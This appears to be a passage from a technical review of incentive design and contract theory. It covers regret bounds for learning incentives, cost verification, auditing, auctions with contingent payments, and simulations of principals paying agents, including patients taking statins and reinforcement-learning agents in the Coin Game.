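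The expected regret, measured against the best menu for a myopic agent, is at most of order √*T* (log *T*)³. This bound shows how regret scales with *T*, but it is of little use in games of realistic length. Even with a constant of one, it exceeds *T* until *T* reaches about 24 million, and the true constant grows exponentially with the size of the problem. In a game of a million rounds, the algorithm would use 531,441 of them to estimate preferences.

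*Learning to Lead* attributes its √*T* rate to the reports. This rate is better than the rates for learning contracts from outcomes alone, but the comparison is not quite fair because the contract problems allow a continuous range of payments, while this principal chooses from a fixed, finite list of actions.

### Patience, commitment and replacement

Delay works only if the principal can wait longer than the agent. Amin and colleagues argue that this is realistic in online advertising, where an advertisement for a film is almost worthless long after the release, while the website selling the space can wait for its revenue. It is less realistic for a provider whose patient may take a drug for decades. A patient who cares about all those years has a horizon almost as long as the treatment, so the provider would finish learning too late to benefit.

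The principal must also be able to commit to the delay. In the delayed search, the provider learns in the first week that the patient accepts 0.5, but must keep paying more than that for another 37 weeks. If it could change its mind, it would cut the payment at once, and a patient who foresaw this would refuse the first offer. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore imagine a third party that collects the agent's choices and releases them to the principal only after the delay. A provider might have a separate office do this.

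Commitment does not remove the agent's advantage. Amin and colleagues' lower bound applies to sellers who announce their algorithm in advance and follow it. In *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019), the leader commits to a strategy for each type it might identify, and the follower can imitate whichever type gets the best treatment. If the provider promised 0.1 to tolerant patients and 0.3 to the others, the tolerant ones would behave like the others, so the provider can do no better than offer everyone 0.3, as it would in a single week.

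The motive to deceive disappears if a new agent arrives each round, because a patient who comes only once has no later offers to improve. Amin and colleagues note that every buyer then does best by behaving truthfully, as long as each price depends only on what earlier buyers did. Agents who stay for a while have some motive to deceive, but less than those who stay throughout. Haghtalab and colleagues interpret the discount factor partly as the agent's uncertainty about whether it will take part in later rounds. Under this interpretation, a patient who expects to stay for about ten weeks behaves much like one with a discount factor of 0.9.

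A provider with many long-term patients could get a similar effect by basing each patient's payments only on the other patients' choices. If all the patients had the same payoffs, the provider would lose very little. If their payoffs differed, it would have to estimate how many patients accept each offer, which would return it to the slower rate of *T*^(2/3), and tolerant patients would keep their rent of 0.2.

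## Which payment schemes can be enforced with and without payoff observation

A provider that knows exactly how many of its patients tolerate the drug well still has to leave those patients a rent of 0.2. Like most principals in contract theory, it has nothing left to learn about the population, so what it can achieve depends only on which payments it can enforce.

Suppose a buyer wants one item and values it at 1. The seller's cost is 0.2 or 0.5 with equal probability, and only the seller knows which.

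| What the buyer can verify | Scheme | Buyer keeps on average | Cheap seller's rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery only | Pay 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Delivery only | Offer 0.2, which only a cheap seller accepts | 0.4 | 0 |
| Delivery and cost | Reimburse the cost | 0.65 | 0 |

A verifiable record of the cost is worth 0.15 to the buyer, all of it from the cheap seller's rent. The sale goes ahead whether the buyer reimburses the cost or pays 0.5, so the two parties together get 0.65 either way.

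Which payments work also depends on when each side learns the cost. A buyer that sees the cost before making its offer can offer that amount, and needs no court. If neither side knows the cost when they sign, the buyer can pay a flat 0.35, the average cost, and keep 0.65 without seeing the cost. This works only if the seller can't walk away when its cost turns out to be 0.5, because it then loses 0.15 by going through with the sale.

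### A regulator that never sees the cost

In *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, Baron and Myerson (1982) study a regulator that has only the firm's own report of its cost and sets the price and a subsidy based on that report. Like the buyer in Laffont and Martimort's example, the regulator can reduce firms' rents by having high-cost firms produce less.

Suppose the buyer now wants many tonnes of a material. The first tonne is worth almost 1 to it, and each further tonne is worth 0.01 less. The seller's cost per tonne is 0.2 or 0.5. If the buyer could see this cost, it would order 80 tonnes from a cheap seller and 50 from an expensive one, and make an average profit of 22.25.

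A buyer that can't see the seller's cost can offer two packages and let the seller choose. If one is 50 tonnes for 25, a cheap seller could take it and earn 15. The other package, for 80 tonnes, must therefore pay 31, to cover the cheap seller's cost of 16 plus a rent of 15. The buyer keeps 14.75 on average. If it shrinks the small package to 20 tonnes for 10, it gets 4.5 less from an expensive seller but pays a cheap one 9 less in rent, so its average rises to 17. The cheap seller still supplies the efficient 80 tonnes.

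How much the regulator should pay the firm depends on how much it minds the firm's profit. *Government Intervention in Production and Incentives Theory* (Caillaud, Guesnerie and colleagues, 1987) surveys this literature and describes the extreme case, in which transfers to the firm cost society nothing. The regulator can then pay the firm the full social value of whatever it produces. The firm chooses the efficient quantity, even though the regulator can't see its cost, and keeps the whole surplus. Hidden costs reduce total welfare only because regulators want to avoid such large transfers, either out of fairness or because raising taxes is costly.

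Some regulators can't make transfers. *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers* (Amador and Bagwell, 2022) gives conditions under which such a regulator can do no better than cap the price.

### Plans that reports cannot support

Payments based on reports can't enforce every plan. Write *q* and *t* for the quantity and payment in the cheap seller's package, and *q*′ and *t*′ for those in the expensive seller's. Each seller must prefer its own package:

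*t* − 0.2*q* ≥ *t*′ − 0.2*q*′  and  *t*′ − 0.5*q*′ ≥ *t* − 0.5*q*

Adding the two inequalities gives 0.3(*q* − *q*′) ≥ 0, so the low-cost seller must supply at least as much as the high-cost one, which a buyer would normally want anyway.

In other settings the same argument rules out the plan the principal wants. Caillaud and colleagues describe a firm run by its workers, who maximise income per head and alone know how productive the firm is. The planner sees only the number of workers and wants more productive firms to employ more people. But an extra worker dilutes the income of the others, most of all where income is high. The two inequalities then imply that more productive firms can't employ more people, whatever the planner pays. The planner's best policy is to set the same staff size for every firm.

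A planner that could verify both output and staff would not face this obstacle. In that model, output depends only on productivity and staff, so the planner could calculate productivity and enforce any staffing rule.

### Why the buyer should share costs

Full reimbursement worked in the first example because the seller couldn't affect its cost. In Laffont and Tirole (1986), *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*, the regulator sees the firm's realised cost, but not how efficient the firm is or how hard it works to keep the cost down.

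In the single-item example, either seller can now let its cost rise by up to 0.4 through slack, such as overstaffing or careless purchasing. Slack makes the seller's work easier, but with diminishing returns. The first bit is worth almost as much to the seller as it adds to the cost, and the last bit is worth almost nothing, so the full 0.4 is worth only 0.2 to the seller. A cost of 0.6 could therefore come from a cheap seller with a lot of slack or an expensive one with little.

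If the buyer reimburses everything, both sellers take all the slack they can, and the buyer keeps only 0.25 on average. The buyer can deduct 0.2 from the reimbursement, since slack is worth that much to the seller, but this raises its average only to 0.45. It keeps more on average with a fixed price of 0.5.

Suppose instead that the seller bears a share *b* of its cost, and the buyer adds a flat amount that lets an expensive seller just break even. The seller then stops adding slack when a further bit is worth less than *b* to it. The average loss from slack is 0.2(1 − *b*)², and the cheap seller's rent is 0.3*b*. The buyer keeps

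0.65 − 0.15*b* − 0.2(1 − *b*)²

which is highest when *b* is 0.625.

| Scheme | Average loss from slack | Average rent | Buyer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reimburse the cost, less 0.2 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.450 |
| Fixed price of 0.5 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.500 |
| Seller bears 62.5% of the cost | 0.028 | 0.094 | 0.528 |
| Choice between a fixed price and bearing 25% | 0.056 | 0.038 | 0.556 |

Neither full reimbursement nor a fixed price can be best here. Under full reimbursement, the last bit of slack costs the buyer money and barely benefits the seller, so making the seller bear a little of the cost removes a lot of waste in exchange for a small rent. Under a fixed price, the first bit of slack does almost no harm, so reimbursing a little of the cost reduces the rent while adding almost no waste.

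In the last row, the buyer lets the seller choose between a contract that pays a fixed 0.275 and one that pays 75% of the cost plus 0.0125. An expensive seller would lose money at the fixed price, so it takes the second contract and breaks even. A cheap seller would earn 0.075 under either contract. By the usual tie-breaking convention, it takes the fixed price and wastes nothing.

When firms can have many levels of efficiency, Laffont and Tirole's regulator offers a menu of this kind, and more efficient firms choose to bear more of their cost. A short menu may be nearly as good. Abito (2017) reports that in a 2003 numerical example by Rogerson, a choice between a fixed price and full reimbursement captured over 75% of the welfare from the optimal scheme. Oxera, an economics consultancy, reports that UK regulators have adopted menus based on a version of the model.

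In theory, the buyer in the example could reach 0.60 by demanding a cost of exactly 0.7 from any seller that claims to be expensive. Caillaud and colleagues consider such schemes unrealistic because a small accounting error would make an honest seller miss the target. A scheme in which the buyer pays a fixed share of the cost still works if the errors average zero and the seller is indifferent to risk.

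The buyer also needs to know that the seller spent the money on the buyer's order. If the seller can book expenses from other projects to this one, it will inflate its reported cost under any contract that reimburses part of that cost, because each extra unit reported brings in cash at no loss. Only a fixed price removes this incentive. Caillaud and colleagues therefore treat a firm that can shift expenses between projects as one whose cost the regulator can't observe.

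### Checking only some claims

Verification usually costs something. Suppose the seller can't add slack, and the buyer can pay 0.1 to verify the true cost. The buyer only needs to check reports of 0.5, because a seller gains nothing by falsely reporting 0.2. With this policy, the buyer keeps 0.60 on average.

Fines further reduce what the buyer spends on checks. If a court would fine a proven liar 2.7, the buyer needs to check only one in ten reports of 0.5. A low-cost seller that lied would gain 0.3 nine times out of ten and lose 2.7 the tenth time, so on average it would gain nothing. The buyer then keeps 0.645. With larger fines, it could check less often and come as close to 0.65 as it liked.

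In practice, fines are limited and audits are sometimes wrong. Baron and Besanko's 1984 model, which Caillaud and colleagues summarise, includes both problems. The regulator in this model audits every firm that reports a cost above some threshold and no others, and it fines an audited firm if its measured cost is low. Laffont and Tirole's regulator never penalises a low cost, because a low cost may result from hard work, which Baron and Besanko's model leaves out.

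In 1979, Robert Townsend applied the idea of costly checks to lending. A borrower privately learns what a project has earned, and the lender can verify this only at a cost. Suppose the project's income is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the lender lends 0.28, and verification costs 0.1.

Without a check, the repayment can't depend on income, because the borrower would always report whichever figure led to the smallest repayment. The lender therefore asks for a fixed sum and checks only if the borrower says it can't pay. When the lender checks, it takes all of the borrower's income, which lets it set a lower fixed sum and so check less often. This is an ordinary debt contract, in which the check corresponds to bankruptcy.

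The lender here breaks even by asking for 0.4. It checks 40% of the time, at an average cost of 0.04, and the borrower keeps 0.18. If the lender took a share of the income instead, it would have to check every time and would need 76% of the income to break even, leaving the borrower with 0.12.

Townsend's argument for debt assumes that the lender either always or never checks a given report. As with the buyer's fines, random checks can do better.

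### Payments tied to what the agent earned

A principal that can verify the agent's payoff at no cost can take a share of it. *Auctions with contingent payments* (Hansen, 1985) showed that a seller can raise more this way than by asking for cash.

Suppose a government auctions an oil field to two firms. The first would earn 1.0 from it and the second 0.6, and either would first have to spend 0.2 on drilling. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. In a cash auction, the firms bid their profits of 0.8 and 0.4, so the government gets 0.4. If they bid shares of the income instead, each bids the share that leaves just enough to cover drilling, which is 80% for the first firm and 67% for the second. The first firm wins and pays 67% of its income of 1.0, so the government's revenue rises to 0.67 and the winner's rent falls from 0.4 to 0.13.

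The firms' bids are closer together in the second auction because drilling takes up a much smaller share of income than the difference between their profits would suggest. Crémer pointed out in a 1987 comment on *Auctions with Contingent Payments* that the seller can bring the bids closer still by adding cash payments, and extract the full surplus. If the government pays 0.19 toward the winner's drilling cost, the firms bid 99% and 98.3%, and the government nets 0.793 of the 0.8 available.

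*Auctions with contingent payments* (Skrzypacz, 2013) surveys the research that followed. By a standard theorem, many cash auction formats raise the same average revenue under certain conditions. The theorem no longer holds when payments depend on what the winner earns, so the choice of format can affect average revenue.

Crémer's scheme has the same weakness as full reimbursement. The winner keeps less than 2% of any extra income, so it has little reason to drill well. In *Multidimensional Auctions of Contracts*, Kong, Perrigne and Vuong (2022) estimated bidders' private information from auctions of Louisiana oil leases in which firms bid both cash and a royalty rate. They found that the government earned less than it would have from cash bids with a fixed royalty, and that development rates were no better.

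A principal that can't observe payoffs can sometimes rely on agents to see and report their own. *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Mezzetti, 2004) studies agents whose payoffs depend on what other agents know. Earlier work had shown that an efficient allocation was impossible in this setting when the agents' information was independent. Mezzetti proves that it is possible if the final payments come after the agents have seen and reported what the decision was worth to them.

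For example, suppose firm B knows whether a mine is rich or poor, and firm A doesn't.

| | Rich mine | Poor mine |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to A | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Worth to B | 0.6 | 0.5 |

A should get the mine if it is rich, and B should keep it if it is poor. No payment based on B's report alone can achieve this. The organiser would have to pay B at least 0.6 to give up a rich mine, but any payment above 0.5 would also persuade B to claim that a poor mine was rich and give it up.

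Now suppose that if A gets the mine, the organiser pays B whatever A later reports having earned. B gets 0.8 for giving up a rich mine, which is more than the 0.6 it would earn from it. If B passed off a poor mine as rich, it would get only 0.2 and lose the 0.5. A's report affects only B's payment, so A neither gains nor loses by lying, and a small bribe from B could defeat the scheme.

A seller can also benefit from such second reports. In a companion paper on surplus extraction (2009), Mezzetti gives conditions under which an uninformed seller can extract all, or almost all, of the surplus from informed buyers.

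### Which measurements should affect pay

When the agent's action is hidden, an extra measurement can make pay less risky. Employees dislike pay that depends on luck, so a firm that pays by results has to compensate them for the risk. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979) works out which extra measurements reduce this cost.

For a principal that doesn't mind risk, his formula for the best pay is

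1/*u*′(pay) = *λ* + *μ* · *f_a*/*f*

where *u*′ is the value of a little more money to the agent, and *λ* and *μ* are constants. The term *f* is the probability of the evidence, given the agent's effort, and *f_a* is how fast that probability rises as effort increases. The agent therefore earns more when the evidence points to more effort. A second measurement *y* should affect pay unless the result *x* already contains everything that *y* could reveal about effort. Formally, *y* is useless if the probability of seeing both splits into two factors, *g*(*x*, *y*) · *h*(*x*, *a*), only one of which depends on the effort *a*.

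Holmström's example is a machine with two parts. A repairer maintains one part, whose average life equals their effort *a*. This effort lowers their utility by *a*², while a payment of *w* raises it by 2√*w*. The repairer can't control the other part, and we suppose that its average life is 0.5. The firm wants an effort of 0.5 and observes the time *x* until the machine breaks down.

- If the firm can't tell which part failed, the cheapest suitable contract pays 4*x*², which comes to 0.5 on average.
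- If it can tell, it pays *x*² when the repairer's part failed and (*x* + 0.5)² when the other one did. This comes to 0.375 on average.

The repairer works equally hard and is equally well off under both contracts. The firm saves a quarter of the wage because it no longer punishes the repairer so heavily for the other part's failures.

Holmström proves that any informative measurement has some value, however noisy, if it costs nothing to collect and use. If it does cost something, the firm can still benefit by collecting it only after bad results, or at random. His proof assumes, roughly, that an agent who wouldn't gain from a small change in effort wouldn't gain from a large one either. *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2018) extends the analysis to cases where that assumption fails.

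By this test, the provider's contract should use a verified measurement of a patient's nausea if nausea is evidence that the patient took the pills, even if the provider has no interest in how the patient feels. The patient's enjoyment of the week's weather is also part of their payoff, but the contract should not use a measurement of it, because it isn't evidence of whether they took the pills.

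The value of extra measurements depends on the agent's attitude to risk. Harris and Raviv (1979) show that a principal gains nothing by monitoring an agent who is indifferent to risk, because it can sell the agent the whole business for a fixed price, and the agent then works as hard as is worthwhile. This works only if the agent can pay that price and bear the losses. In Dütting and colleagues' example with three hidden actions, the agent is indifferent to risk but the principal can't charge the agent anything, so seeing the action would still be worth 0.5.

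### What a leader can induce

Engineers have studied a version of the problem in which the principal influences the agent through its own later action, which can be a payment or something else. In Ho, Luh and Muralidharan (1981), *Information Structure, Stackelberg Games, and Incentive Controllability*, the leader announces a rule, the follower acts, and the leader then responds as the rule requires. This leader sees the follower's action before it moves, whereas the leaders in earlier sections commit to a strategy that doesn't depend on what the follower does.

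The leader first works out which pair of actions would be best for itself if the follower simply obeyed. It then announces a rule of the form

leader's action = planned action + *A* × (follower's action − desired action)

and chooses *A* so that the follower does best by taking the desired action. If such an *A* exists, Ho and colleagues call the problem linearly incentive-controllable, and the leader does as well as if it controlled both parties.

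In a simplified version of one of their examples, a follower that takes action *u* gets −2*u*² + *hw*, where *w* is the leader's action and *h* is how much the follower cares about it. The follower chooses 0 if *w* doesn't depend on *u*, but the leader wants it to choose 1. At *u* = 1, the first term falls at a rate of 4 per unit of *u*, so the leader has to raise *w* at a rate of 4/*h* to offset the loss. That rate is 4 when *h* is 1 and 40 when *h* is 0.1. When *h* is 0, the follower doesn't care what the leader does, so no rule works even though the leader sees everything.

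A leader could also threaten to ruin the follower unless it takes the desired action. Ho and colleagues prefer gradual rules because carrying out such a threat may hurt the leader too, in which case the follower may not believe it.

Electricity pricing is one application of the method. Suppose another unit of electricity is worth 10 to a customer at first and 1 less for each unit already used, and the company wants to sell its full capacity of 8 units. A price of 2 per unit does this, and a fixed charge brings in the rest of the revenue that the regulator allows. The company needs only a meter to enforce this scheme, because it already knows how much the customer values each unit and doesn't have to observe it.

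The leader doesn't always need to see each action separately. In Başar (1989), a leader observes only a random weighted sum of its two followers' decisions. Under some conditions, a rule that is linear in this sum still gets both followers to do what the leader wants.

These results assume that the leader eventually knows everything the follower knew when it acted. If the follower keeps some information private, the leader has to give the follower a reason to reveal it. Ho and colleagues discuss a firm whose headquarters allocates resources between two divisions that might exaggerate their needs. In the solution, headquarters pays each division a bonus based on the other's profit, so that each cares about the total, as in the scheme for the mine.

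### When seeing more does harm

Unlike the principals discussed so far, one that can't keep its promises may be better off seeing less. Suppose a buyer values a good at 1, and the seller could invest 0.1 to lower its cost from 0.5 to 0.2. If the seller could rely on a promise to pay 0.35, it would invest, and the buyer would keep 0.65. But once the buyer sees a cost of 0.2, it will want to pay only 0.2. A seller that expects this doesn't invest, so the buyer pays 0.5 and keeps 0.5.

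Oxera's *In praise of the economics of regulation* (2018) describes the same problem in regulated industries, where firms may underinvest because they expect the regulator to tighten the price cap once it has seen their actual costs. The ratchet effect has the same cause.

In 1995, Jacques Crémer gave another reason for a principal to limit what it observes about an agent. Suppose keeping the job is worth 0.5 to an able employee, and effort lowers their payoff by 0.1 but raises their chance of success from 50% to 80%. An employer that sees only results will replace anyone who fails, since failure suggests low ability. Effort then raises the employee's chance of staying by 30 percentage points, which is worth 0.15. This is more than the 0.1 they lose through effort, so they work. An employer that can observe ability directly will keep an able employee even after a failure, so the employee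 no longer has a reason to work.

Andrea Prat showed in 2005 that it can also matter which thing the principal sees. Suppose an expert must choose between options A and B, and A is right 70% of the time. Half of experts always know the right answer, and the others get it right 80% of the time. No expert knows which kind they are. The principal decides whether to rehire the expert before learning the result.

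If the principal doesn't see the choice, the expert has no reason to depart from their own judgement. If the principal does see it, choosing A makes the expert look better. Experts who follow their judgement choose A 70% of the time if they are the better kind and 62% otherwise, so the chance that an expert is the better kind is 53% after A and 44% after B. An expert who believes that B is right may therefore choose A to keep the job, even though B would be right 79% of the time. In Prat's analysis, the harm comes from seeing what the expert did, while seeing how the decision turned out is helpful.

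A principal that can commit to a contract avoids these losses, because it can promise to ignore what it sees. Such promises can be optimal. In another 1984 model that Caillaud and colleagues describe, by Baron and Besanko, a regulator signs a two-period contract with a firm whose cost doesn't change. The best contract repeats the best one-period contract. In the example with many tonnes, the buyer learns the seller's cost from the package the seller chooses first, but offers the same two packages again.

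In the proof, offering different terms in each of the two periods is equivalent to offering a random choice of terms in a single period, and randomness doesn't improve the best one-period contract.

*Harnessing Information in Incentive Design* (Velicheti, Bose and Başar, 2025) considers a principal that commits to a rule for responding to the agent's action. It proves that receiving a signal about the state of the world before announcing the rule never raises the principal's expected cost, whatever the signal. For any fixed rule and pattern of responses, the expected cost is a weighted average of the costs in each possible state. The principal picks the combination with the lowest expected cost, and it can choose better if it first learns something about the state.

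In the first example, the state is one of two, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. The principal's cost is 1 if its action and the agent's fit the state, and 5 otherwise. A principal that knows the state can always get its cost down to 1. One that doesn't know it has to use a single rule, which works in the more likely state and fails in the other, so its expected cost is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6. The agent would choose to reveal nothing, because its own cost falls from 3 to 2.6 when the principal doesn't know the state.

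The interests of the two sides don't always conflict in this way. In a second example, the agent does best by revealing the state completely, which lowers its expected cost from 2 to 1.75 and the principal's from 2 to 1. If the principal instead paid for its own imperfect source of information, at the price Velicheti and colleagues assume, its total cost would fall only to 1.88.

The agent in this model must commit to its disclosure policy before it learns the state, and the principal must be able to rely on that commitment. If the agent could choose its report after learning the state, it might prefer to lie in one of the two states, and the principal would then have no reason to believe it. A firm might make such a commitment by agreeing in advance to let an outside auditor publish its costs.

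## Simulations of incentive learning

Several of the regret bounds in earlier sections exceed the loss from never paying anything, so they can't show whether an algorithm is worth using. A simulation can show this because it measures the actual regret over a game of realistic length. It can also show what happens when the agent violates the theory's assumptions, but so far researchers have mostly simulated agents that satisfy them.

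### Paying patients to take statins

Dogan and colleagues simulate 2,100 weekly rounds, or about 40 years of treatment. The provider has action feedback, so it sees how much medicine the patient took and how much their care cost. The costs come from Pittman and colleagues (2011), who found that care cost $11,102 a year for patients who took about 30% of their statins and $10,198 for those who took about 90%.

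The simulated patient values a year of healthy life at $100,000. Their weekly payoff is the value of the health they expect to gain from their doses, minus a discomfort penalty that grows with the square of the share of doses taken. Dogan and colleagues fit the spread of these expectations so that unpaid patients choose the four adherence levels about as often as real patients did in an earlier study. They then draw ten patients, one of whom appears in the table.

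| | None | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's weekly cost | $214.56 | $213.52 | $203.47 | $195.59 |
| Saving compared with none | $0 | $1.05 | $11.09 | $18.98 |
| Patient's payoff | $0 | −$1 | −$4 | −$7 |
| Minimum incentive | $0 | $1 | $4 | $7 |
| Saving after payment | $0 | $0.05 | $7.09 | $11.98 |

An informed provider would pay this patient $7 a week for high adherence. It would pay only three of the other nine, because five already prefer the highest level and one dislikes the drug so much that inducing high adherence would cost $34 a week. Averaged over all ten patients, perfect incentives would save the provider just under $4 a week, or about $8,000 over 2,100 weeks.

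Random offers are expensive by comparison. For each level, the provider draws an amount between −$35 and $78, where a negative amount is a charge. A patient who is roughly indifferent between the levels collects about $55 on average. In one of Dogan and colleagues' exploration settings, the provider makes about 108 random offers, which cost $5,000 to $6,000 in total. A longer exploration phase cut regret by 71% in their runs, so exploring less would not solve the problem.

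They plot the gap between the learned incentives and those of an oracle that knows all the average payoffs, but they don't state its size. The calibration suggests that the provider's own costs are harder to learn than the patient's payoffs. These costs have a weekly standard deviation of more than $120, while high adherence saves only $7.88 more than medium adherence. The provider would need about 2,000 weeks at each level for that difference to be twice its standard error. Seeing the patient's payoffs would not reduce the number of weeks needed.

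An earlier version of the paper simulated a shipping company that pays a carrier to combine deliveries and pickups, with five or ten possible routes and up to 40,000 rounds. The learned incentives approached the oracle's about as closely with ten routes as with five. The theoretical bound rises more than fivefold between five routes and ten, so at least in this case it greatly overstates how much harder learning becomes with more routes.

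### Buying stored energy from a company that is still learning

*When the Agent Learns Too* simulates a utility that pays an energy company, the aggregator, to reserve battery capacity for the grid. For example, an aggregator controlling a thousand electric cars that each draw 2 kilowatts could offer up to 2 megawatts. Each arm is a range of capacity, and each round is a one-hour contract. The utility again has action feedback, but the aggregator has to learn its own average profits from noisy results.

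The aggregator picks an arm at random with probability 10/√*t* in round *t*, and otherwise picks the arm with the highest average profit plus payment. The tests use five or ten arms and up to 40,000 rounds, with five runs of each setting. These are the average rewards with five arms:

| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 | Arm 4 | Arm 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility's reward | 29 | 1 | 14 | 26 | 15 |
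| Aggregator's payoff | 14 | −24 | −4 | 19 | 29 |
| Minimum incentive | 15 | 53 | 33 | 10 | 0 |
| Utility's net reward | 14 | −52 | −19 | 16 | 15 |

Each round, the oracle pays 10 for arm 4 and keeps 16, while a utility that pays nothing gets arm 5 and keeps 15. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth only 1 a round, or about 40,000 over the longest game.

After the first 214 rounds, the learning utility makes a random offer with probability 5/*t*^0.3, or about 11,800 random offers in 40,000 rounds. By a rough calculation from the published figures, each such offer usually leaves it about 36 worse off than the oracle. Random offers alone would then lose it around 400,000, ten times what it would lose by never paying. Only after roughly 100 million rounds would the total loss from random offers be smaller than the loss from never paying.

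The paper reports that regret grows more slowly than *T*, which is consistent with this result. This guarantees that learning eventually becomes worthwhile, but 40,000 hourly contracts take more than four years. The utility has more to gain with ten arms, where the oracle nets 61 and a utility that pays nothing gets 35. Over the longest game, never paying would lead to a regret of about a million, compared with roughly 650,000 for the random offers.

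The paper also plots how far the learned payments are from the oracle's, without stating the figures. The distance shrinks in longer games, but it is a poor guide to losses because the oracle pays for only one arm. A utility that settled on arm 5 and paid nothing would lose 1 a round, and so would one that paid 11 for arm 4, though the first would be 10 away from the oracle's payments and the second 1 away.

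### Binary search against random offers

Scheid and colleagues compare their halving-search algorithm, IPA, with Dogan and colleagues' ε-greedy policy on a task with five arms and 10,000 rounds, averaging the results over 100 runs. The agent knows its payoffs, and the principal's rewards have a standard deviation of 1. The comparison also includes a third principal that knows the agent's payoffs from the start but, like the other two, has to learn its own average rewards.

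IPA's regret is almost the same as the informed principal's, while the ε-greedy policy does much worse. In this task, the best arm leaves the principal 0.62 a round at the minimum incentive, well above the 0.25 from the next best. A principal that never paid would get 0.24 a round and have a regret of 3,800.

IPA's search takes 70 rounds here. Tracing it with the published payoffs gives a regret of about 32, which the informed principal avoids. Both still have to find the best arm, and for these payoffs the standard lower bound on the regret from doing so grows as about 16 log *T*, or roughly 146 at 10,000 rounds.

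Scheid and colleagues tried twelve exploration settings for the ε-greedy policy and kept the best. With less exploration, regret grew in proportion to *T* in some runs, and with more, the random offers added too much regret. Even the best setting made random offers in about 2,000 of the 10,000 rounds. Its safety margin was still 0.12 at the end, when the payment needed for the best arm was only 0.26. They didn't tune the constant that sets this margin, so tuning it might improve the policy somewhat. IPA needs no such tuning. The ranking was the same with 100,000 and a million rounds.

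This test isolates the value of knowing the agent's payoffs, because the informed principal and IPA face the same task and differ only in what they know about the agent. In Dogan and colleagues' simulations, the oracle also knows the principal's average rewards, so the gap between the oracle and the learner combines the effects of not knowing the agent's payoffs and not knowing the principal's.

The simulations compare action feedback with full knowledge, and no principal sees the agent's payoff after each round. But payoff feedback reveals less than full knowledge, and IPA already nearly matches the informed principal, so seeing payoffs could hardly have helped on this task.

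### Contracts between artificial agents

*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) studies longer tasks, in which each outcome also determines the situation the agent faces next. The principal can't see the agent's actions, so its contracts pay for outcomes. It offers a new contract in each situation, and payments can't be negative.

In their introductory example, the agent acts twice. Each time, it can work at a cost of 0.8 and produce a good outcome 90% of the time, or do nothing and produce one 10% of the time. A good outcome is worth 14/9, or about 1.56, to the principal. The agent is willing to work if the principal pays 1 for each good outcome. The principal then keeps 0.5 per step on average, or 1 in total.

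The principal could earn about 1.06 if it could commit to offering no payment in the second step after a bad first outcome. The agent would then accept 0.9 for a good first outcome, because that outcome would also give it the chance to earn more later. But once a bad outcome had occurred, the principal would rather break this promise and pay 1 again. Ivanov and colleagues look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which neither side would want to change its plan at any later point, so their solution excludes such promises.

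How much the principal knows about the agent differs between the theory and the experiments:

- **Theory.** The principal knows both sides' payoffs and how actions lead to outcomes and new situations. The method alternates between finding the agent's best response to the current contracts and finding the best contracts for that response. In a game of *T* steps, it reaches an equilibrium in at most *T* + 1 iterations.
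- **Training.** Neither side starts with a model of the task, and both learn from experience. But the principal has access to the agent's Q-function, its running estimates of the long-run payoff from each action, so it can calculate how the agent would respond to any contract.
- **Validation.** The principal keeps the contracts it has learned and offers them to a separately optimised agent whose estimates it can't see.

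The principal learns its contracts with access to the Q-function, which covers every action, including its later consequences. Payoff feedback would cover only one chosen action at a time. In validation, the principal loses access to the Q-function, but it only has to use contracts it has already learned. The validation therefore shows that the contracts still work without this access, but doesn't show that a principal could have learned them without it.

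The contracts came close to the equilibrium on randomly generated decision trees. Small errors in the estimates could make a real agent prefer a different action, so Ivanov and colleagues propose "nudging", which means adding a small extra payment. This serves the same purpose as the safety margin in the bandit algorithms, though their contracts worked well even without it.

They also test two agents in the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player collect coins on a seven-by-seven grid for 50 steps. Each player values coins of its own colour five times as much as coins of the other colour. The players would do better overall if each left the other's coins alone, but each gains by taking any coin it can reach. The principal wants to raise the players' total payoff while paying as little as possible, so it needs information about their payoffs even to measure its own success.

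The learned contracts again came close to an equilibrium. They also achieved much higher welfare than a simpler, hand-written payment rule with the same total subsidy. This comparison shows the benefit of choosing carefully when to pay, but it doesn't vary what the principal can see.

A principal could try to learn without the Q-function by treating each complete set of contracts as one arm of a bandit. Ivanov and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues that takes this approach in a nearly identical model. The number of arms makes this difficult. With only 10 possible contracts in each of 20 situations, there are 10²⁰ complete sets.

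### What the tests compare

| Test | What the principal sees while learning | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Statins (Dogan and colleagues) | Chosen arm and its own cost | Oracle that knows both sides' payoffs |
| Stored energy (*When the Agent Learns Too*) | Chosen arm and its own reward | The same |
| Five arms (Scheid and colleagues) | Chosen arm and its own reward | Learner that knows the agent's payoffs; ε-greedy policy |
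| Decision trees (Ivanov and colleagues) | Outcomes and the agent's Q-function | Equilibrium |
| Coin Game (Ivanov and colleagues) | Outcomes and the agents' Q-functions | Equilibrium; hand-written payments |

Only Scheid and colleagues compare learners with different information about the agent on the same task. None of the tests compares a principal that gets payoff feedback with one that gets only action feedback. Vasileiou and colleagues also use simulations to illustrate how quickly their price-setting planner learns when it can observe the agents' responses but not their costs.

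### Agents that depart from the model

The agent in Scheid and colleagues' test never makes a mistake, which favours IPA because IPA never rechecks its results. An agent that erred in 1% of rounds would have about a 50% chance of making at least one mistake during the 70 rounds of search. A simulation could vary the error rate to measure how much such mistakes worsen IPA's performance.

The aggregator in the energy test makes mistakes, but *When the Agent Learns Too* proves that this type of learner errs no more often than the paper's theorem allows. The test therefore shows how the method performs when its main assumption holds, not how quickly it fails when the agent errs more often. Ivanov and colleagues come closest to testing robustness, because their principal faces an agent it did not train with, though that agent still tries to maximise the same payoffs.

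The statin study has this problem too, even though it uses real data. Dogan and colleagues match the simulated patients to the choices of real patients who weren't paid, and those choices can't determine what the payoffs are worth in money. That scale comes from the assumption that a year of healthy life is worth $100,000. Halving both this value and the discomfort cost would fit the data equally well and halve every minimum incentive. Offering money to real patients could show which scale is right, but simulating more rounds couldn't.

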